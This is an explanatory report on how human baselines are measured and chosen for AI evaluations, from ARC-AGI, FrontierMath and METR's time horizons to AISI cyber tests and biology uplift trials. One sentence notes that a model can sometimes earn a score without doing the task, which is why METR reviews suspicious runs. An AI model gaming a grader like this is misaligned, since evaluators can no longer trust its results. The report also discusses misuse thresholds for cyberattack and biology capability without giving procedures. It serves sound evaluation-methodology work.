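ARC Prize changed its approach for the next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions. A system's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with a person. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first used the second-best player on each level as its baseline, then switched to the median player after finding that a lucky early choice could decide who came second. The switch and a change to the score cap together raised results by only about half a percentage point.

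Even this median leaves out participants who didn't complete the level, since someone who got stuck has no final count of actions (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People finished 145 (42%) of the 342 attempts that ARC Prize released for the 25 public games. The "median human" on a difficult level is therefore a typical successful player, who is probably better than the typical participant.

### Individuals or teams

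Most human baselines measure people working alone, although people usually ask a colleague for help with a hard problem. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* shows how much this can matter. In 2025 the research organisation put around forty strong mathematics students and specialists into eight teams at MIT. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% of the problems, more than the average team, which solved 19%. But the teams' combined score, counting every problem that at least one team solved, was 35%.

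Epoch AI thought the fairest figure for the contest was between 20% and 30%. The average was too low because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects. The union, which counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, was too generous because it gave people eight attempts at a problem and the model only one. It also differs from what a large team would achieve, since a team has to choose which member's answer to submit and will sometimes choose the wrong one.

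Individuals are cheaper to test than teams and give more data. Forty mathematicians working in teams produced only eight scores. Individuals are also the natural baseline when the concern is a beginner acting alone. When a policy refers to an expert-backed team, as Anthropic's CB-2 threshold does, a baseline from individuals will make the model look more impressive than it should. Definitions of AI progress also vary in whether they refer to individuals or groups. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI at roughly the performance of the median individual today, but one of its suggested definitions of *superintelligence* is a system that does about as well alone as it does with many people helping it.

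### Time and money

An evaluator can give people and the model the same time, the same budget, or whatever each would have in real use. Equal time is simple but tends to favour the model. The human teams in the FrontierMath comparison had less than 12 minutes per problem if they worked through the problems one by one, and the model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Participants who answered a survey said they spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, and Epoch AI considered it very possible that people would have done substantially better with more time. If a real attacker or employee would have weeks, a baseline from one afternoon will underestimate what they can do.

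Payment affects effort too. ARC-AGI-2 participants received $115–150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle they solved. According to the forum post, the most profitable strategy was to skip any puzzle that looked slow to solve, so some failures counted in the human average may come from people who could have solved the puzzle but moved on. A fixed set of puzzles and a bonus for the total score would have given participants more reason to persist.

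Giving people and AI systems equal budgets seems fairer, but the result can quickly go out of date. When ARC-AGI-2 launched, ARC Prize estimated that each puzzle cost $200 for OpenAI's o3-preview, which scored about 4%, and $17 for a person, so the price of one AI attempt would have paid for nearly twelve people. The forum post later put GPT-5.2 at 52.9% for $1.90 per puzzle, less than the $5 bonus a person received for each correct answer. Evaluators who base a threshold on equal spending therefore need to record the date and the prices they used.

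For misuse, it makes sense to set limits that match those of the person in the threat scenario. The EU Code of Practice, for example, describes the outsiders who might steal a model.

### Tools, including earlier AI systems

Burnell and colleagues say that people in a baseline study should have at least the same tools as the AI system. They want evaluators to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose enough for evaluators to separate the parts. But some tools prevent a test from measuring what it is meant to measure. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, its score reflects how well it searches.

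A comparison can be unrealistic even when the people and the AI have the same tools. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of AI performance, includes a diagnosis test based on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the human baseline came from generalist physicians without search. That baseline can help show what doctors know and how they reason, but it is weaker evidence of how they perform at work, where they can look things up and refer patients to specialists.

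The hardest choice is whether to let people use earlier AI systems. Epoch AI let its teams search the internet and write code but banned generative AI. A ban keeps the baseline stable from year to year, but allowing earlier systems gives a better picture of what people can already do when a new model comes out. *From AGI to ASI* calls human performance "a moving target" because better technology and education make people more capable. If any tool were allowed, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and using it, so some cut-off is needed. A dated list of permitted tools makes the baseline easier to reproduce than a phrase like "publicly available resources" does.

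The choice of tools can change the conclusion. Suppose the ten experts in the invented example could use last year's AI model and their mean score rose from 39 to 51. The new model, still at 48, would no longer beat the average expert. That result would suggest that the new model alone offers little beyond what an expert with the old one can do. But misuse thresholds usually concern what the same expert could do with the new model, which this comparison would not measure.

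### Which people

Members of the general public are the easiest group to recruit and the right one for tasks that need no training. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's scores on ARC-AGI-2 and their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background, so the designers lost little by testing the public. On a virology test, the same people would presumably do little better than guessing. A sample described as "the public" also may not represent the wider population. The 458 participants for ARC-AGI-3 all came to a testing centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize did not control for demographics.

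Some human baselines are assumed rather than measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* includes two tests, one of simulated office work and one of household tasks for robots, with an assumed human baseline of 100% because the designers chose tasks that people do routinely. The assumption may be roughly right for folding laundry, but the average person solved about 60% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, whose designers were also aiming for puzzles that people would find easy.

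Novices are the obvious comparison for thresholds about beginners, provided the evaluator defines who counts as a novice. A biology graduate who has never worked in a laboratory is a novice by only some definitions. Comparing a system with practitioners shows whether it matches the people who now do the work. Leading specialists are hard to find and expensive, but they may be the only useful comparison for a threshold about inventing something new. If only the top two of the ten invented experts specialised in the test's subject, the specialist mean would be 63, which is 15 points above the model's score.

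Biology testing now uses "expert" to mean something closer to a practitioner. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, compares its model with biologists on SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions. The biologists answered only questions in their own areas, and a score of 33% beats their median. Matching questions to expertise sets a harder standard than asking every biologist everything, yet Reflection's model scored 48.5%, and the lowest of the thirteen models in the comparison scored 43.2%. Because all the models beat the median expert, that comparison no longer distinguishes between them. A comparison with the top tenth of biologists might, but it would require testing many more biologists.

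### Two proposals for a standard population

Burnell and colleagues want to replace these local choices with one broad sample. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A large, demographically representative group of adults would take the same tests as the AI system, and evaluators would report what share of the group the system outperforms on each faculty. Everyone in the group would have at least an upper secondary education (finishing high school in the US), because many real-world situations require skills people develop through schooling.

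The proposal makes a claim such as "human level" much easier to check. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. Reporting the faculties separately also prevents a high memory score from hiding a low planning score. But estimating the high percentiles requires a large sample, since only about ten people in a thousand score above the 99th. The evaluator must also decide which countries the sample should represent, and the education requirement excludes a large share of the world's adults.

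Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the whole world population as the comparison group without testing it. They place each task on a scale on which about one person in B^L succeeds, where L is the task's level and B is a base that sets how fast the levels get harder. If B is 10, about one person in a thousand can do a level-3 task. To calibrate the scale, they collected existing human results, including school tests such as PISA and TIMSS, an open reasoning test called ICAR, and the UK Biobank health study. They then gave language models a description of the people who took each test and asked them to estimate how the world's population would have done.

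This would let evaluators set a human reference point for tests that no person has taken. It also showed that the same level can correspond to very different shares of people. The best-fitting base was about 32 for tasks that are hard because of their volume and about 5 for knowledge, so level 3 means roughly one person in 33,000 for volume and one in 130 for knowledge.

The accuracy of the estimates varied by test. Romero and colleagues checked them by giving the language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking for the results of the full sample. On ICAR, the estimates were off by an average of 3–4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted subgroup scores, so the language models helped. On TIMSS, the average error was 12–16 points. The estimates there had a correlation of about 0.5–0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83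 for the unadjusted subgroup scores, so by that measure it would have been better not to adjust the scores. Romero and colleagues hope that better models and calibration will close the gap, but they warn of Western bias and report that errors grow with cultural distance. Nobody has results from a true world sample to check the final step against.

### Whether either proposal suits a misuse threshold

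A representative sample of adults would include few people like the attackers described in companies' misuse thresholds. If a model outperformed 99% of adults at reasoning, evaluators still would not know what a chemistry graduate could do with its help. Burnell and colleagues accept a version of this limit, saying that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system in the setting where people will use it. Using equal conditions and stating uncertainty, as they insist, would still improve a misuse study, but the study would need a different sample.

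The world scale could also help estimate how many people can already do something. Suppose one person in 100,000 can complete some task unaided, which is about 80,000 people worldwide. If a model enabled one in 1,000 to do it, the number would be about 8 million. These figures are invented. In practice, the figure for people using the model would have to come from a trial, because the scale describes what people and AI systems can do separately. The unaided figure would be uncertain too, because the data behind the scale include few very hard items. Neither figure would show how many of these people intend harm.

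A misuse threshold needs a reference group drawn from the threat scenario it covers. For "meaningful help to a novice", a developer might choose people with a science degree but no laboratory experience. Each would work alone for two weeks with a search engine and the AI systems available on a named date. The developer could then compare their median score with that of similar people who also had the new model. If critics object that two weeks is too short for a determined attacker, the developer could repeat the study with a longer limit.

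## Measuring human performance on the same tasks

A developer that has defined its comparison group, such as science graduates with no laboratory experience, still has to find out what those people can do. Researchers have often been careless about this. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) cites a claim that software had surpassed people at classifying images, which was based on a study with one human annotator. Models also appeared to beat people on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, but for some of those tests the published accounts left out how many people took part or how the researchers recruited them.

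Cowley and colleagues want evaluators to use the methods of experimental psychology. Their framework has three principles: allow for differences between human and machine cognition, give people and machines matched trials, and follow good practice for research with human participants. Applying these principles to a current AI system takes a sequence of practical steps, and mistakes at each step usually show up in the data.

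### Collecting the baseline

Measurement starts with a pilot, in which a few people who will not be in the main study try the tasks. Cowley and colleagues use pilots to check that people understand what to do, that the work is no more taxing than expected, that the pay is fair and that the software works. When a task is faulty, capable people tend to fail it while doing well on everything else, or most of them give the same "wrong" answer. Keeping a faulty task in the study lowers the human score and can make the model look better than it is, particularly if somebody has already adjusted the model's prompts to get around the fault.

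Throwing out every task that people fail creates the opposite bias. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study by the research non-profit METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) dropped 5 of 71 very short tasks because more than one person had failed them. That may be sensible for tasks meant to take seconds, but it makes people's success rate on the remaining tasks (236 of 249 attempts) a poor guide to how often they fail at such work.

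The research team should stay out of the human sample, because its members already have ideas about how to do the task. Participants from online panels need careful screening. When Cowley and colleagues ran an experiment on a crowd-working site, 10% of the trials were attention checks or questions with a clear right answer, and 134 participants remained after the quality checks. Inattentive people score near chance, get obvious questions wrong and answer implausibly quickly. Keeping them lowers the human score and favours the model. But an evaluator who drops people for doing badly on the test itself will overestimate what the group can do, so the screening questions have to be separate from the scored ones.

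Participants also need practice with the interface. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5–15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If each person gets the tasks in a random order and people get faster over their first few, they are still learning the interface. Their recorded times are then too long, which makes a model that completes the same tasks look more capable than it is. Practice tasks fix most of this, as long as they don't give away how to solve the scored ones.

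Pay should encourage people to persist, which the bonuses for ARC-AGI-2 may not have done. Cowley's group paid roughly $15 an hour. The crowd-working site pays per task, so the group used the speed of pilot participants to set the rate. METR gave its contractors bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues concede that this encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. A cluster of failures long before the time limit is a sign of this problem, which lowers the human success rate and so makes the model look better by comparison. A bonus for speed can also shorten the times of those who succeed, which makes the model look worse if the evaluator uses those times to label difficulty.

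People and the model should have the same instructions, materials and definition of success. Where that is impossible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls on developers to report the differences, along with the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they had. Scores that vary with the participant's screen or browser may indicate a mismatch that puts some people at a disadvantage and lowers the human average. A mismatch can also raise human scores, for example if participants use forbidden AI tools. METR recorded its contractors' screens and discarded attempts in which they had done so.

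The evaluator should record when each person starts, pauses and stops, and why anyone gives up, because dropouts are rarely a random sample. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in two and three hours, and two quit after six hours. The geometric mean of the successful times (the square root of two times three) is about 2.4 hours. Labelling the task with that figure makes it look easier than it was, because it ignores the two people who worked for six hours without finishing. A model that completes the task then gets too little credit. If the evaluator reports success rates instead and leaves out the dropouts, the human rate will be too high, which also makes the model look worse by comparison. A low completion rate on the longest tasks is a warning sign of this bias.

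Finally, graders should not know whether a person or a model produced the work. Someone who distrusts AI may mark it down, and someone impressed by fluent prose may mark it up. An evaluator can put all the answers in one format, include some duplicates to check that they get the same marks, and ask the graders to guess the source of each answer. If the graders guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has failed. METR mostly avoids the problem by scoring tasks with software. But a model can sometimes earn the score without doing the task, so METR also has several people review suspicious runs.

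### Why identical conditions can be unfair

Testing people and a model under identical conditions can measure the wrong difference between them. Cowley and colleagues compared how well people and an image classifier could learn a new category from one example. People have a lifetime of experience with real objects, so the team used images of meaningless computer-generated ones and named the categories with letters. People also forget what they have just seen, while software does not, so the team gave participants blurred reminder images.

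After a single example, people recognised the new category in 95.8% of easy trials and 70.4% of hard ones, compared with 54.4% and 36.7% for the classifier. With five examples, the classifier did better on the hard trials, at 79.6% against 71.9% for people. The blurred images shown as reminders were a reasonable aid because the study did not test memory, although the team acknowledges that some participants may have simply compared them with the new image. In a study of a job that depends on memory, the same aid would have made human performance look better than it is.

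*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* discusses the difference between *performance*, what a test-taker does, and *competence*, what it is able to do. The way a task is administered can make the two differ, and earlier work the paper cites found that a task's incidental demands can mask a model's abilities. Evaluators can address this by adjusting their setup before the main test. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first try a new model on separate development tasks, choose the software that connects it to its tools, and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set.

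Human participants usually get one sitting, perhaps in an unfamiliar computing environment after a day's work. They can't repeat the same test, because they will remember it. The nearest human equivalent to tuning a model is letting people practice, rest and then try a second, similar problem. Without these steps, the evaluation compares a well-prepared model with people who may be tired or out of practice.

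The number of attempts matters most when the evaluator counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves a task on 20% of its attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. The 20% figure should be compared with the success rate of people who each tried once, and the 89% figure with the chance that at least one of ten people succeeds, or that one person succeeds at least once in ten real chances. The higher figure may still be the relevant one for a decision about misuse, because an attacker can often retry, but it isn't evidence that the model is more skilled than a person on a single attempt.

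Limits on the model can bias the comparison in the other direction. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it limits models to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments they read and write, for each task in its set of shorter cyber tasks. The cap keeps results comparable over time, which is useful for tracking trends. But it understates what newer models can do, so the capped results are poor evidence that people are still ahead.

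### Virologists on their own subjects

Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities.

Matching questions to specialities rules out one dull explanation for a low score, namely that people were answering questions outside their field. It also means that the virologists sat different tests. To say that a model beat a particular virologist, an evaluator should score the model on her questions. Suppose she gets 30% of hers right and the model gets 40% of the whole test right. If her questions were unusually hard and the model managed only 25% of them, she did better than the model. (These figures are invented.)

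A model that can take only part of the test should be compared with the experts' score on that part. Reflection, the developer of Beam, gave it only the questions that need no images. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 172 of the 279 questions need images, which leaves 107. Reflection compared Beam with the experts' score on that text-only subset, 21.1%, even though this differs from their overall average by only one point. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 used 322 questions, so Beam and GPT-5.5 may not have taken the same test, and ranking them by score could be misleading.

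An expert average near 22% is a little puzzling, since these people had matched questions and a search engine. The questions may be very hard, but the answer format could also keep experts from showing some of what they know, or some of the official answers could be wrong. An evaluator could check by having several specialists answer the same questions independently. If they agree with one another but not with the official answer, the evaluator should suspect the official answer. If they disagree with one another, the field may not have a settled answer, and it would be hard to justify calling either the model or the virologists wrong.

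### How METR timed software professionals

Kwa and colleagues at METR needed to know how long people took on each task, rather than how well they scored. They used three sets of tasks. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. The remaining 66 tasks were single steps that take seconds, such as choosing the right file. METR's staff timed themselves on these with a special web application, because the usual system added seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt.

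The contractors who attempted the longer tasks had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The study used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, but 21 of the HCAST tasks had only a researcher's estimate of how long a person would need.

HCAST and RE-Bench measured human performance differently. On an HCAST task, contractors worked until they reached a target score, and METR used the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the task's length. On RE-Bench, contractors had eight hours to score as high as possible. METR therefore set the task length at eight hours and counted a model as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The RE-Bench contractors could use AI tools, so that average may be higher than it would have been for unaided people.

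On HCAST, 286 of roughly 460 attempts succeeded. METR excluded the failures when estimating task lengths, partly because measuring how the chance of success grows with time would have required many more attempts at every task. It also thought that many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruption or the wrong expertise. That argument is fair for people who got bored but weaker for those who misunderstood a hard problem, since models do that too. Kwa and colleagues accept that excluding failures makes task lengths too short and so underestimates models, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

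Other choices also change the result. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would raise average task times by about 25%. Handling failures with survival analysis, which would count someone who gave up after six hours as needing more than six, would also raise task times. METR adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors.

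Familiarity with the work can matter far more than any of these choices. METR took five real issues from one of its own software projects and compared how long the project's maintainers and outside contractors took to fix them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On a harder issue, the maintainer needed 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113 and submitted work that still needed changes before it was acceptable. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Five issues is a small sample, but the gap is so large that "the time a professional needs" means little unless the evaluator specifies whether the professional already knows the project.

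### From task times to a time horizon

METR combines the human times with a model's successes and failures to calculate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. The time horizon does not measure how long the model works.

The calculation assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as the logarithm of the human time rises. Using logarithms means that going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the horizon and *β* a number that sets how steeply success falls, the chance of success is

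p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR runs the model several times on each task and finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the results. The curve crosses 50% at the horizon, where *t* equals *h* and *t/h* is therefore 1. For a model with a horizon of one hour and a *β* of 1 (both invented), the curve gives the following:

| Human time on record | Model's chance of success | Human time if every record doubles |
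|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 50% | 2 hours |
| 4 hours | 20% | 8 hours |

The last column represents a slower group of people. The model's successes and failures have not changed, but the 50% point is now at two hours, so its horizon has doubled. Doubling both *t* and *h* in the formula leaves *t/h* unchanged, so the new horizon fits the data exactly as well as the old one.

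The horizon's doubling period is unaffected. For example, one model might have a horizon of 30 minutes and another, released seven months later, a horizon of an hour. Measured against the slower group, their horizons would be one hour and two hours, which is still a doubling in seven months. This is why METR has more confidence in its trend than in any one model's horizon.

A release decision usually depends on the level of a model's time horizon, however, and that level changes with the human times used to measure it. Suppose a policy requires new safeguards at a horizon of eight hours. If every human time were doubled, models would reach that threshold seven months earlier, because horizons double every seven months. Switching from contractors to maintainers would have a larger effect. If maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast on every task, each horizon would shrink by the same factor,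 and models would reach eight hours 16 to 29 months later. A threshold stated in hours therefore needs to specify whose times it is based on.

Even the trend is reliable only if the errors are similar for short and long tasks. Suppose the best model's true horizon rises from 30 minutes to two hours in a year, doubling every six months. If the recorded human times for tasks over an hour are all double the true times, the later horizon will appear to be roughly four hours and the doubling period four months. METR acknowledges this problem and credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks had no measured human times. Systematic errors in the times assigned to those tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

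The problem worsened as METR added harder tasks. In the larger task set it announced in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates (METR, 2026). In the previous version, 6 of 14 such tasks had measured times. These long tasks matter most for evaluating the strongest models, and METR considers measurements of those models' horizons unreliable above 16 hours.

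In a statistical review in March, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of individual measured human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging the measured times of four people would shrink the factor of three to about 1.7 if their errors were independent.

The review also found that the longest recorded times are probably too long, because when measurements are noisy, the tasks that rank longest tend to be ones whose times were overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Dropping failed attempts has the opposite effect, making the recorded times for long tasks too short. Nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out, so evaluators should not assume they do.

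Measuring the long tasks properly would be costly. METR describes both building the tasks and timing people on them as "super expensive". At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the 2,529 hours in the original study would cost about $250,000, before bonuses and staff time for reviewing the recordings. Four attempts at each of the 26 long tasks that lack measured times would take at least 832 hours and add at least $83,000, and some of those attempts would fail. A company deciding whether to release a leading model could easily afford this, though it would be a lot for a small research group.

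### A 32-step cyberattack that people take 14 or 20 hours to complete

Evaluators can sometimes get human results without recruiting participants. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the Institute's methods, points out that public security competitions record how hundreds of people performed and how long it took for someone to first solve each challenge. But players publish their solutions, so models may have seen them. The time to first solution also comes from the fastest competitor, so it understates how long a typical specialist would need and makes a model that solves the challenge look less impressive. When AISI writes its own challenges, it has to find people to attempt them.

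One of AISI's own tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an early version of Anthropic's model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours, a figure based on judgement rather than the recorded times of specialists.

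*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's research paper on the same test, gives a figure of 14 hours for a human expert in its abstract. Either estimate may be reasonable, depending on the expert the estimator had in mind. But if a company had promised safeguards for attacks that take a specialist two working days (16 hours), whether this test counted would depend on which estimate the company used.

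The abstract also suggests why the number of steps is a poor substitute for time. The best run among the paper's seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%). The later steps evidently take people longer. AISI does not use the test to calculate time horizons, because it has only two tests of this kind.

A measured baseline would need conditions that suit both humans and models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes five runs per model in the original study, each with up to 100 million tokens and a standard set of security tools. The model's software also condensed its working record so that the model could continue through long runs. Human specialists should have the same tools and be allowed to keep notes, and they would need several days because people don't work well for 20 hours straight.

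Professionals timed on the task would also need to know that the simulated network has no active defenders and that setting off an alert carries no penalty. Otherwise they might spend hours avoiding detection, and their recorded time would overstate the model's achievement. The estimates of 14 and 20 hours could contain the same error if the people who made them were picturing a careful attack on a real company.

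The expense would be easier to justify because the steps fall into nine milestones. If the evaluator recorded when each specialist reached each milestone, even those who never finished would provide useful times for the earlier stages. Testing five specialists for up to 20 hours each would take at most 100 hours. Five people are too few to represent the whole profession, but the results would probably show whether 14 or 20 hours was closer and how much specialists differ.

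## Trials that compare people with and without AI help

A human baseline comes from people working without the model, but most misuse thresholds concern what people can do with it. In an uplift trial, researchers give the model to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare their results with those of the other half, the control group. The trial needs a control group because the same beginner cannot make a first attempt both with and without AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways the researchers did not think to measure, so if one group does better by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

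The two methods can give quite different impressions of the same technology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology a range of hard problems to solve on a computer. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a baseline comparison would put the strongest model, which scored 49.2% working alone, far ahead of experts without AI, who scored 32.5%. But novices who could consult several models scored only 25.3%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. These results suggest that how much of a model's ability its users can draw on varies from test to test and can't be judged from the model's own score.

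### From recruitment to grading

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an eight-week trial in a physical laboratory in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. They admitted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so "novice" here means new to laboratory work rather than to biology. Testing a threshold about people with no scientific education would require different participants.

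An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers, so the research team could not steer promising students into one group. Seventy-seven people got access to AI and 76 formed the control group. Zhang and colleagues used a weaker method for ten of their participants, who alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in talent, but what they learn from a chatbot on one task may help them on a later task without it, which would make the AI's contribution look smaller than it is.

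The control group in the laboratory could search the web, watch videos, and read textbooks and discussion forums. Software blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Neither group could email, send messages or post questions, because Hong and colleagues wanted to imitate a beginner working without human help. A chatbot presumably helps such a person more than someone who can ask a biologist, so the result applies best to people working alone.

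The treatment also has to stay the same throughout, which is harder with AI than with a drug. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version for the length of the study, but neither trial did so. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 six weeks into their eight-week trial and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through, although only 11% of participants used it. Adding new models makes sense if the trial is meant to measure what the public can do with whatever models are on sale. It is a serious flaw if the trial is meant to inform a decision about releasing one model, because nobody can tell which model produced the effect.

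In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such randomized controlled trials (RCTs) or similar studies, and sorted their difficulties into nine kinds. They classed only one, keeping the treatment constant, as specific to language models. The other eight have precedents in fields such as medicine and economics, though the usual remedies do not always work.

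One of those eight is contamination, when people in the control group get hold of the treatment. If 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 30% succeed with it, the true gain is 20 points. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, its success rate rises to 15% and the measured gain falls to 15 points. In Hong and colleagues' exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged activity on their own platform but could not rule out AI use elsewhere. Most people answering the written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for doing well, which Zhang and colleagues argue gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to try hard.

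*STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that people in the treatment group often use the AI less than researchers expect, and that some do not know they can upload pictures of their experiments for advice. In the laboratory trial, 40% never uploaded an image, even though everyone had received four hours of chatbot training before being assigned to a group. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to AI, which may be smaller than the effect of using it well. Most of the specialists interviewed for STREAM thought that participants in a study of a model's maximum effect should have training or prior experience. There would be less reason to train participants in a study of typical users.

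Dropouts raise a similar problem. Twenty-five participants left the laboratory trial early or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them in the main analysis as not having finished. Excluding them could have made the groups less comparable, for instance if frustration with a chatbot led weaker members of the AI group to quit. The choice affected whether the *p*-value for the first of the three core tasks was below the customary limit of 0.05. (The *p*-value is the chance of a gain at least as large as the one observed if the AI made no difference.) With everyone included, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group passed, with a *p*-value of 0.059. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a *p*-value of 0.025.

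Participants know whether they have a chatbot, since there is no placebo for one. Those without it may feel disadvantaged and give up sooner. Graders, however, can work blind. In the laboratory trial, two couriers who had no part in scoring collected and intermixed the two groups' samples, so the staff who tested them could not tell which group each sample came from.

Hong and colleagues also registered the outcomes publicly before participants started work. Each task had a pass mark and an easier milestone, and the main outcome was passing all three core tasks. The team lowered one pass mark after the trial ended, to allow for limits on the materials it had supplied. It did so before learning who had used AI, so it could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

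### The moving control condition

When the first trials began, a person with a search engine fairly represented a beginner before a new model's release. Hong and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey, published the day before their trial started, in which 34% of US adults had used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. The share among undergraduates was probably higher. Most people in an "internet only" group now have to give up a tool they normally use. They keep what chatbots have taught them but may be out of practice at searching, so they could do better or worse than the 2021 novices in OpenAI's threshold.

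The alternative is to give the control group whatever AI was available before the new model. This measures how much the new model adds to existing AI. In an invented example, 10% of beginners succeed with no AI, 25% with last year's model and 30% with the new one. The new model triples the success rate compared with no AI, but adds five percentage points compared with last year's model. A developer could accurately report either result, and the second sounds much less alarming.

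Companies differ on which tools the comparison baseline includes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of one of Amazon's models in which the control group had a traditional search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The paper also surveys company policies and quotes Meta's baseline as "textbooks, internet, existing AI". The same model could therefore cross a threshold under Amazon's approach but not under Meta's, even if both companies agreed about what it can do.

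The group with older AI is the better control for deciding whether one more release changes anything, although small gains can add up unnoticed if the baseline moves with each release. A trial with three groups (no AI, older AI and the new model) would compare the new model with both older AI and no AI, but it would need 50% more people, and more still to detect the smaller of the two differences. A developer that can run only two groups could keep the same older model for the control group in later trials. The practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study proposed shared conventions for baselines and controls, which would at least stop each developer from choosing its own.

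### Large gains on a computer, smaller ones in the laboratory

The early trials found little effect from AI help, but they were small and tested models that are now very old. Gupta and colleagues summarize RAND's 2024 red-team study, in which 15 teams worked on a biological planning exercise with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.64). A study with only 15 teams could easily have missed a real effect, and the models dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

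By 2025 a small trial had contributed to a release decision. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with 8–10 people per condition and, in Gupta and colleagues' summary, found an uplift ratio of 2.53. According to Zhang and colleagues, this kind of evidence was one factor in the model's stricter safety designation. A trial this small cannot give a precise ratio, but the company did not need one to justify a precaution.

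Zhang and colleagues' own result is the largest among the more recent trials. They report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies only when success is rare. If half the answers had been right without AI, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise to 81%, or 1.6 times as many correct answers. Gupta and colleagues repeat the misreading in their table of earlier studies, which lists the figure as an increase in accuracy.

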